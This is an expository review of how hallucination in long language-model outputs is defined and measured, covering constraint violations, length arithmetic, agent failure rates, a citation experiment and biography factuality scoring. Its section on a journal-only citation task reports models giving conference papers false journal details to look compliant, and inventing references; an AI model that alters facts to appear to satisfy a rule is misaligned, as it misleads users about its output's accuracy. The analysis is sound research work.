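# Hallucination in long outputs: how departure from a task's constraints is defined, measured and linked to length

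## What hallucination means when the output is long

In the study of large language models, hallucination means generated text that reads as sound but lacks support. It may state something that is not in the source document, contradict the facts, or clash with what the model wrote earlier. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means vivid perception without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes the borrowing as contested, since some critics hold that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it. One-line answers contain hallucinations too, but a long report, story or chain of reasoning raises the further question of whether the text becomes less reliable as it goes on or there is simply more of it to be wrong.

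A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, including the user's request, any attached documents and its own output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. This basic loop doesn't go back to correct earlier tokens, so a wrong figure in the second paragraph is still part of the input when the model writes the tenth, just as a correct figure would be.

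*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to suspect that length contributes to hallucination. First, a model continues text written by people during training but continues its own text in use, so one wrong token can lead to others, though experiments are needed to show whether errors compound this way. Second, attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text, tends to favour nearby words over distant ones, so in a long answer the source and the instructions may have less influence than the paragraph just finished. Measuring an effect of length requires a definition of error, and the literature has several.

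### One summary and the ways it can fail

Suppose a model is asked to summarise a 40-page report on a city's bus service in at most 500 words, without naming any individual. According to the report, ridership rose 12% in 2025. The report attributes this figure to the operations director, Maria Lindqvist, and gives no reason for the rise.

The oldest definitions compare the output only with its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where Lee and colleagues used it in 2019 for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it came to cover any span that the document does not support, even a true one. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues then made it standard to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source ("ridership fell in 2025"), from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify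 from the source ("ridership rose because fares fell"). The explanation in the second example may well be true, but a reader of the summary will take it for one of the report's findings.

Most requests to a chatbot come with no source document at all. Huang and colleagues therefore divide hallucinations by what the text departs from. Factuality hallucinations depart from real-world facts, either by contradicting them (Edison developed the first practical telephone) or by fabrication (building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed). Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or from the output's own logic, and the examples are homely:

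- instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris;
- context inconsistency: the document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the summary moves it to mountain ranges;
- logical inconsistency: the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and concludes that x = 3.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with the input. They treat factuality separately, as something that needs an oracle outside the model. In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games have taken place. The answer is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another,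 a user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to a document that places them on Mars. The model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits the same separation to Augenstein and colleagues. The distinction is clear but awkward to apply, because the training data become the reference and few outsiders can inspect them. Bang and colleagues build their own tests on Wikipedia and assume that the models trained on it.

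Identifying a contradiction within a response requires no outside reference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define this kind of contradiction formally in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. They split a response into atomic propositions $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$, each carrying one unit of meaning, and write $\varepsilon_i \oplus \varepsilon_j$ when two of them are incompatible. A response is logically inconsistent if it contains at least one such pair. Similarly, they define a breach of instructions as a response that leaves at least one of the query's instructions unsatisfied. A response can fail in several of these ways at once. In their example, a model asked for Biden's achievements as president says he took office in 2020 (it was January 2021), introduces his record in office, and then credits him with tariffs introduced during Trump's term. The response contradicts the facts and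 itself, and it does not do what the user asked.

*Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines hallucinations as generations that violate the human instructions, given the task and the context. This definition does not depend on truth, because any definition based on truth would count correct responses to some requests as hallucinations. For example, a user who asks for a novel wants untrue sentences, and a user who sets a counterfactual exercise ("suppose that insulators conduct electricity") wants reasoning from a false premise.

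Another way to handle the fiction problem is to judge the text against a reference specified by the task. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and first-party reports, defines hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated reference frame. For the bus summary, that frame is the report, so a sentence about the city's first bus line opening in 1927 may be true and still lack support. The survey also uses a third verdict, unknown, alongside supported and unsupported. Missing support is a failure when an answer must rest on a given document, but in an open search for facts about the world, failing to find a source leaves the claim undecided.

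For Liu and colleagues, stating the reference means specifying a reference world (what is true for this task), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Suppose the prompt includes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. Under their definition, an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. They treat claims of unknown status more leniently than a strict reading of Yu and colleagues would. The difference is large for summaries, because the document often neither supports nor contradicts a plausible cause that the summary adds.

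Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, supplied the piece that ties these definitions together. They describe a factual question as a set of constraints, each paired with a verifier, a function that takes the generated text and returns 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. A request for a word that starts with "e" and ends with "t" contains two constraints. The response is an error if any verifier returns 0. Their experiments used Llama-2 models, now long superseded, but the description does not depend on them, and they note in passing that instructions to a model are constraints as well. Four candidate sentences for the bus summary come out like this:

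| Candidate sentence | Supported by the report | True | Names no individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridership rose 12% in 2025, according to operations director Maria Lindqvist. | yes | yes | **no** |
| Ridership rose because fares fell. | **no** | perhaps | yes |
| The city's first bus line opened in 1927. | **no** | yes | yes |
| Ridership fell in 2025. | **no** | **no** | yes |

The Lindqvist sentence is the most faithful of the four, but it is the only one that breaks the user's rule. Comparing sentences with the report won't catch that violation. Searching for personal names will, but it will also pass the other three sentences, which are less faithful.

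Two conditions do not fit in the table. The 500-word limit applies to the whole text, so a summary can exceed it even if every sentence is acceptable on its own. Consistency has to be judged by comparing sentences with each other. If a report does not contradict itself, it cannot support two incompatible statements in a summary, so checking the summary against the report will in principle catch at least one of them. A novel has no source to check against, so its later chapters can contradict only the earlier ones.

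### Does a broken instruction count?

"Hallucination" is often used broadly enough to include departures from a task's constraints. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into 11 types, one of which is output that misses the required format, length, subject or tone. *Last Layer Logits to Logic* (2025) also lists failing to follow instructions among hallucinations. Li and colleagues start from a general definition that counts any response outside the set of acceptable ones as a hallucination, so the word covers every wrong response.

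Liu and colleagues object to this. They use the term only for a mistaken picture of the world, not for errors a system can make with a correct one. Their example is an agent, a model that acts through software, told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports clicking Submit, it has hallucinated a button. If it had described the page correctly and then ignored the goal, they would call that an instruction-following error. The distinction matters in practice because better access to the source may prevent an invented cause but will not stop a summary from naming Lindqvist.

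In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a model that answers "I don't know" has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer when the question is reworded without adding hints, or when the instructions or sampling settings change, because this shows that the information was accessible. They call an error that survives every variant a confabulation. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major venues, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but a gap this large is hard to attribute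 to chance.

The objection is stronger when the instruction concerns length. If exceeding a 500-word limit counts as hallucination, every 620-word summary contains a hallucination by definition. An experimenter would then find more hallucination in longer outputs simply because the definition counts excess length as hallucination. Du and colleagues are still right that no fixed standard of truth works for fiction or counterfactual exercises. Their examples show that an instruction can change the reference, but not that every instruction is part of it.

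Two separate terms are therefore more useful than one. A constraint is any condition that a correct output must satisfy, such as agreeing with the report, staying under 500 words, naming nobody or not contradicting page one. A hallucination is generated content that the task's reference does not support. That reference may be a source, the facts, the instructions or the text so far. Instructions serve as a reference when they establish what is true for the task, as the premises of a puzzle or a counterfactual do. By these definitions, the invented fare cut is a hallucination. The Lindqvist sentence and the 620-word summary break constraints but are not hallucinations, so they need to be counted separately.

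### Four lengths

"Long" is as loose a word as "hallucination". In the bus example, four quantities can grow:

- the input, if the report runs to 400 pages where it had 40;
- the output, if the user wants 2,000 words where 500 would have done;
- the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer;
- the number of turns, if the user sends the summary back five times for revision.

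All four add to the context length, the total number of tokens in front of the model when it writes the next one, though by very different amounts. At 500 words a page, the 40-page report has 20,000 words, so going from a 500-word summary to a 2,000-word one lengthens the whole context by about 7%. If the last quarter of the longer summary contained twice as many errors as the first, context length would be a poor explanation. The content of that quarter would be a better place to look, since the most important findings probably went in early. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls a related possibility facts exhaustion, in which a model can keep to its more reliable knowledge in a short response but has to use details it is less confident about in a long one. The paper also considers two competing explanations, that errors spread from one part of a response to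 the next and that conditioning on a long text is difficult. All three predict that longer responses are less accurate.

Unlike the text that the other lengths measure, the reasoning trace may be hidden from the evaluator. Yu and colleagues distinguish between systems that disclose the full trace, a summary of it, or nothing. Even a full trace is generated text and may not accurately record the computation that produced the answer. An error in the trace may or may not appear in the answer, so error counts for the two measure different things. Output length should therefore mean the length of the answer the user receives, excluding the reasoning.

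The number of turns is the hardest kind of length to isolate. By the fifth revision, the context is longer and includes four more sets of instructions, any of which may conflict with the first. Each turn's output also becomes input to the next. If the fifth version breaks the ban on names, the cause might be that the rule is now far back in the conversation, that newer requests compete with it, or that the model has copied an early mistake into each later version.

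### More errors or a higher error rate

Most of the formal definitions above count a whole output as a failure if it contains a single error. Liu and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if it contains a false claim. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call a response an error if it leaves at least one constraint unsatisfied, and Li and colleagues call a response inconsistent if it contains a contradictory pair. Under such a rule, long texts fail more often than short ones even if nothing about the model changes with length.

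The arithmetic is short. Let each statement be wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. One statement is right with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ are right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a fixed error rate of 2% per statement:

| Statements | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error | Error rate per statement |
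|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 2% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

As outputs get longer, a reader who checks whole documents sees them go from mostly error-free to almost never error-free, while a reader who checks single statements sees no change in the error rate. For a person who has to sign a 200-statement document, the 98% risk that it contains at least one error is what matters. Getting that risk back to 33% would take an error rate of about 0.2% per statement, a tenth of the original. But the 98% is not evidence that the model becomes less accurate as it writes.

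That further claim is called drift, meaning that the error rate per statement rises, or adherence to a constraint falls, as the generation or conversation goes on. (*Last Layer Logits to Logic* uses "logic drift" to mean answers that conflict with the question's intent and with a knowledge graph.) Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first statement to 3% at the two-hundredth. The expected number of errors is again 4, and the chance of at least one is again 98%. Whole-document counts would not distinguish this model from the steady one, but counts by position would. The drifting model averages 0.22 errors in its first twenty statements and 0.58 in its last twenty, while the steady model averages 0.4 in both.

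Real errors are seldom independent. If they cluster, so that some texts are riddled with them and others clean, the average number of errors stays at $np$ while the share of flawed texts drops below the formula. Something of the kind appears in reasoning traces. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used Claude 4.5 to label traces sentence by sentence. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model the traces averaged 32 steps, and 13.74% of the steps contained incorrect or unsupported information. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 99% of traces with at least one bad step. The final answer was hallucinated in 48.33% of cases. Either the bad steps bunch together in some of the traces, or many traces recover from them, and the averages alone cannot separate these. (The labelling also drew on whether the final answer was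 correct, which may have tied the step labels to the outcome more closely than an independent reading would.)

Contradictions need their own baseline because the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows much faster than the text. Twenty statements form 190 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so a text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many. The tenth statement has nine earlier ones it could contradict, while the hundredth has 99. If every pair carried the same small risk, the rate of contradiction per statement would rise through the text. That would count as drift by the definition above, even though the model handled each pair as well at the end as at the beginning.

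The constant-rate model has been tested most thoroughly on AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the agent has a half-life. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. The process is memoryless, meaning that the risk in the next minute does not depend on how many minutes have passed. Ord found that the model fit data from the evaluation group METR roughly as well as METR's own, more complicated curve, and suggested using it as a baseline for measuring departures. He now thinks, however, that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

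Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against length cannot support that conclusion, and the reason also applies to text. Suppose half of all documents are easy to summarise, with a constant error rate of 0.5% per statement, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 8%. Summaries of 20 statements are then error-free 55% of the time. A single constant rate fitted to that figure would predict that about 0.2% of 200-statement summaries are error-free, but the true share is 18%, nearly all from the easy documents. An analyst who did not know about the two groups would conclude that the model's error rate falls as it writes. Mixing easy and hard documents can hide a rising rate in the same way.

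Running the same task twice can distinguish a constant failure rate from a rising one. If the rate is constant, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a task twice as long. If the rate rises within a task, both runs succeed more often than the single long run, because neither reaches the later part of the longer task, where failure is more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's records. In one release of the data, the results for five frontier models were evidence against a constant or declining rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the next release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Even the first result could instead be explained by human time being only a loose measure of difficulty, and Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can settle the question.

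*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to that design, with 10,664 agent runs on generated tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline in success, as a constant error rate per step predicts. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models near perfect up to some critical length and then dropping sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate. The geometric decline is compatible with a constant rate but, by Zhao's argument, does not prove it.

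The most direct evidence of drift in written text is the error rate by position across many outputs of the same length, or the error rate per statement for the same task at several lengths. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports data by position. Models answered prompts that requested five facts in one response, and accuracy fell by about 5% with each place in the order. A constant error rate would not produce this decline, but it could occur if the later questions were harder, so the comparison needs the same fact asked first in one prompt and last in another. Position and difficulty are even harder to separate in long summaries and biographies, because the model itself chooses what to leave until the end.

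## Reference lists under a journal-only rule: keeping one constraint by breaking another

In the bus summary, the sentence that named Maria Lindqvist was faithful to the report but broke the user's rule. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, gave language models a task where accuracy and the user's rule constantly conflict. The models had to list famous journal articles on computer science topics where the best-known papers mostly appear at conferences. A model that lists the papers it has seen most often will break the rule. It can keep the rule by listing papers that did appear in journals, or by falsely attributing the famous ones to journals.

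### The experiment

Niimi tested two models, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off and at medium. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which does not let users turn reasoning off completely, ran at minimal and high. For each of 25 topics, such as federated learning and diffusion models, Niimi requested ten articles in a single prompt, for a total of 250 records per setting and 1,000 overall. The models had no search tool, so they had to rely on what they retained from training. Each record had to include authors, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, plus a confidence from 0 to 100 that the paper existed exactly as described. The prompt prohibited explanations and ended with "All fields must be filled in."

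Twenty undergraduates checked the records. They searched Google Scholar for each title and wrote down the entry they found, or "Not found", and Niimi reviewed the results. There were three classes of error:

- violation: the paper exists, but it is a conference paper or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review);
- distortion: the paper exists, but the record has altered details that make it look like a journal article;
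- fabrication: no such paper exists.

A separate score measures authenticity, regardless of the journal rule. A real paper with accurate details scores 2, one with some wrong details scores 1, and an invented paper scores 0. An accurately cited conference paper therefore scores 2 even though it breaks the user's journal-only rule.

| Share of 250 records | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
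|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| conference paper | 64.0% | 11.6% | 57.6% | 24.0% |
| preprint | 10.8% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| **Distortion** | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| conference paper given a journal | 2.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| preprint given a journal | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| **Fabrication** | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| **None of the three** | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |
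| Score 2 | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| Score 1 | 36.0% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Mean score | 1.480 | 1.556 | 1.572 | 1.372 |

The "none of the three" row comes from subtraction. (For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, Niimi prints a fabrication rate of 8.8% in one place, but the count of 20 records in 250 gives 8.0%.)

With little reasoning, both models mostly listed real papers that broke the journal-only rule. With more reasoning, these violations fell steeply, but distortions roughly doubled. Fabrications doubled in Gemini and rose from 20 records to 27 in GPT-5.2, though the GPT-5.2 increase is not statistically significant. Even the significant results deserve some caution, because the test treats the 250 records as independent when they came in 25 lists of ten.

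### One altered record

Wu, Xu, Wang and Long presented Autoformer, a model for forecasting time series, in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (volume 34 of the proceedings, pages 22419–22430). With reasoning on, a language model listed the paper with the right authors, title and year, but placed it in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, volume 35, number 10, pages 1–15. That journal exists, but it did not publish the paper. The record counts as a distortion and scores 1. If the model had given the NeurIPS details, the record would have broken the journal-only rule and counted as a violation, with a score of 2. A list written without reasoning contained a violation of this kind. It cited Informer, a related forecasting paper, as a conference paper, with correct details down to the page numbers.

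Users can see that the Informer entry breaks their rule without looking anything up. The Autoformer entry appears to comply, and a quick search turns up a real paper by the right people. Some automatic checks would pass it as well. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only titles when they measured how often 13 models produced invalid references (between 14% and 95% of the time). Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a weighted score,

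$$s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. They counted a reference as existing if $s$ was at least 0.85. A reference with the right title, authors and year scores at least 0.95 however wrong its venue is.

### Where the violations went

Most of the change in Niimi's counts was towards what the user had asked for. This supports a milder description than Niimi's own conclusion that reasoning models trade honest violations for distortions that are hard to detect. In GPT-5.2, violations fell by 154 records, from 187 to 33, while distortions rose by 15 and fabrications by 7. The other 132 went to the group with none of the three errors. By the definitions, this group must consist of real papers that appeared in journals, though some have wrong details. In Gemini, violations fell by 100, while distortions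 and fabrications rose by 15 each and real journal articles by 70.

This also makes it hard to call the journal-only rule unsatisfiable, as Niimi does. GPT-5.2 with reasoning found 163 real journal articles for 250 places. By contrast, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) includes 444 sets of instructions that no text can satisfy, such as using the word "telephone" while avoiding the letter "e". Across 15 models, responses nearly always included the required word and almost never avoided the banned letter.

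The evidence for a trade-off looks stronger when we count only real papers that were not published in journals. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 listed 199 such papers and gave 12 of them (6%) a false journal. With reasoning, it listed 60 and gave 27 of them (45%) a false journal. For Gemini, the share rose from 9% without reasoning to 33% with it. Reasoning might have led the models to change venues they could recall correctly. It might also have led them to drop papers they recalled as conference papers, so that papers whose venue they had wrong made up a larger share of the rest.

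### The error rate depends on the constraint

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' definition, in which each constraint has its own verifier, handles this task easily, but it gives no single error rate until someone chooses the constraints. The same 1,000 records give these rates:

| What counts as an error | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record openly lists a conference paper or preprint | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
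| The paper does not exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| The paper does not exist or has a false journal | 12.8% | 21.6% | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| The paper does not exist or any detail is wrong | 44.0% | 33.6% | 36.8% | 50.8% |
| The record is not a real journal article | 87.6% | 34.8% | 78.8% | 50.8% |

Reasoning helps both models by the first and last measures and harms both by the second and third. By the fourth, it helps GPT-5.2 and harms Gemini. A violation breaks a constraint without being a hallucination, so the first and last aren't measures of hallucination. By the other three, reasoning harms Gemini, but whether it helps or harms GPT-5.2 depends on whether a wrong page number counts as a hallucination.

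The result changes again if a record must be a real journal article with every detail correct. By this strictest standard, reasoning improved both models, GPT-5.2 by a great deal and Gemini perhaps only slightly. The published counts don't include the number of records that meet both requirements, but they do limit what it could be. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, at most 31 of the 250 records qualify. With reasoning, 166 records were fully accurate and at most 33 of those could have broken the journal-only rule, so at least 133 qualify. For Gemini, the number rises from at most 53 without reasoning to at least 58 with it.

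A similar trade-off appears with instructions that don't concern factual accuracy. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using prompts with checkable instructions such as "no commas". With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which the models followed every instruction fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance improved by 5.3 points for instructions about counting and overall structure and worsened by 8.5 for those about exact form. Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same split then appeared in four models from another family. So the better compliance in the journal experiment is not a general effect of reasoning either. Length explains part of the loss on exact form, which shrank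 to about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length.

Error rates also depend on whether fields or whole entries are scored. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and asked for the full reference entries of 931 named papers. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Each entry had eight or nine fields, so if errors had been independent, fewer than a quarter of entries would have been entirely correct. Errors instead clustered in the same entries, often because the model had substituted another paper's authors, title and venue together. Models with search still got details wrong, but error rates for models working from memory should not be applied to models that can search.

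### Did the models know the right venue?

Niimi argues that the models alter facts they have demonstrably memorized. The evidence is indirect. Autoformer has many citations, and an earlier paper, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), found that GPT-4.1 reproduces the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. But that paper also reports exceptions. Niimi had asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers with no journal-only rule and let it leave uncertain fields blank. GPT-4.1 listed the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method for giving a model documents to draw on, under a journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. That paper appeared at NeurIPS and has over 12,000 citations. GPT-4.1 also listed another well-cited paper under NeurIPS when it had appeared in a journal. A journal-only rule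 cannot explain either error. In general, GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors much more readily than venues, so a wrong journal may be just a recall error.

A direct test would be to ask the same model, at the same setting, where Autoformer appeared. If the answer was NeurIPS, the altered record would be what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion, an error on something the model can get right when asked differently. If the answer was the IEEE journal again, the rule would be a less likely cause. The reasoning traces might also help, but Niimi did not analyse them.

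The invented papers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Of the 57 that the two models produced with reasoning on, 25 were surveys or reviews and 19 were attributed to IEEE journals. Niimi interprets this as a strategy, since a review in a broad journal is plausible on almost any topic. But a review title is also easy to generate by adding "a review and outlook" to the topic. Judging whether reasoning plays any part requires knowing how many of the 35 papers invented without reasoning were of the same kind.

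### The rule, the reasoning and the missing way out

Every list in the experiment was subject to the journal rule, so the results can't show whether reasoning would have the same effect without it. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) come close to testing this in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without a journal rule or search. The share they could verify rose from 78.3% at low reasoning effort to 84.8% at high effort, with increases in every research field they displayed. They matched only titles and authors, so a reference that put Autoformer in the wrong journal would still have counted as verified. Even so, their result is evidence against the general claim that reasoning makes models invent more papers.

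Zhao, Tang and Qian instead imposed a rule without varying reasoning. When they required references from a given span of years, the four models almost never listed one dated outside it (0.1% to 2.6% of references). But the share of references that could be matched to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Models can evidently obey an instruction at the expense of truth without a change in reasoning. Part of the fall probably occurred because the models knew little about recent work, since every span ended in 2025. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that all ten models tested fabricated more when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, by 19 percentage points overall.

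The prompt in the journal experiment made the trade-off harder to avoid by requiring ten articles, with every field filled in and no explanation. A model that could think of only six suitable articles was not allowed to return just those six, and it could express doubt only through the confidence figure. Niimi reports that reasoning does not lead to honest acknowledgment of limits, but the experiment cannot establish this because the prompt ruled out such an acknowledgment. Niimi sensibly advises letting models say "I don't know" or giving them a fallback answer, though the experiment did not test this. The GPT-4.1 study gave a weaker form of permission by letting the model leave fields blank, but 68 of its 100 records still had wrong details and another 17 were invented.

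The results come from one task and two models, so they show that a trade-off can occur under these conditions, but not that it is a fundamental limitation of reasoning. They are even weaker evidence about length. Every list had ten entries and each model had only two reasoning settings, so the results can't show whether errors would keep rising with a longer trace, level off or fall. For plain instructions, Senthil Kumar found little connection between trace length and success, with correlations of about −0.10 for instructions about counting and structure and +0.18 for those about exact form.

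## Biographies of increasing length

Biographies are better than Niimi's ten-entry lists for studying how hallucination relates to length. A model can write 100 or 500 words about the same actor, and most of its sentences make claims that can be checked, often against the subject's Wikipedia page.

### Turning a biography into a score

The usual way of scoring such a text comes from *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023), which splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each fact against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. In an example from *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024), the sentence "Iggy Azalea (born 7 June 1990) is a rapper and singer" yields five facts: she was born; she was born on June 7; she was born on June 7, 1990; she is a rapper; and she is a singer.

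The score of a text $y$ is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in the text, $C$ is the source, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over the texts it writes, excluding requests it declines. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. The formula weights all facts equally, so "she was born" counts as much as the date of birth. *OpenFActScore* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. The formula also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts, as Min and colleagues warned.

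Min and colleagues wanted to score 6,500 texts, which would have cost $26,000 with human checkers, so they built an automatic version of FActScore and reported an error rate below 2%. However, it can mark true statements as unsupported. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty may correctly say that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore marks the statement as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it.

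SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches the web instead. A language model rewrites each fact to make sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's title), discards facts irrelevant to the request, sends five Google queries for each remaining fact and judges the results. This takes nearly half an hour per text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* introduced BAFE, which combines Wikipedia with web search and needs fewer searches. It first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page, then sends a single Google query only if the page does not support the fact.

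To compare the three methods, the Singapore researchers had three students check 786 facts from 18 biographies and took the majority verdict as the truth:

| Method | Agreement with the students | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The students could use the whole internet, whereas FActScore checks each fact against one Wikipedia page. Part of its low agreement with them therefore comes from using different sources, and would remain even if FActScore checked every fact against the page correctly.

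Much of the work published in 2026 uses another metric, VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extracts only verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences for context, and checks each one against web search results. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE, VeriScore and two newer methods as baselines. One of the newer methods, VeriFastScore, uses a small model trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. Researchers now use FActScore's checker less, but they still use its list of people.

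Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used 495 of those biography prompts and audited VeriScore by hand. Two of them labelled the same 300 claims independently and then agreed on a verdict for each. VeriScore matched that verdict on 84% of the claims, while the two people had initially matched each other on only 78%. Where they had initially agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the "errors" it reported were true statements it could not confirm. Checking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points.

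A precision of 90% therefore means little unless we know which checker produced it. Comparing short and long texts is more reliable, provided the same checker scores both and makes the same mistakes on both.

### Do the correct facts come first?

Precision is one number for the whole text, so it does not show where the errors are. Spataru and colleagues wanted to know whether models begin with correct facts and then switch to incorrect ones. They called this semantic drift and devised a score for it. Write $s_i=1$ if fact $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and cut the text after fact $k$. The score averages the share of correct facts before the cut and the share of incorrect facts after it, at whichever cut makes that average highest:

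$$SD=\max_k\ \frac12\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i+\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}(1-s_i)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of facts, and an optional setting $m$ excludes cuts that leave fewer than $m$ facts on either side. A text scores 1 if all its correct facts come before its incorrect ones.

Suppose a biography has ten facts, five of them correct, in the order 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0. The nine possible cuts give:

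| Cut after fact | Correct before | Incorrect after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.81 |
| **3** | **3 of 3** | **5 of 7** | **0.86** |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.81 |
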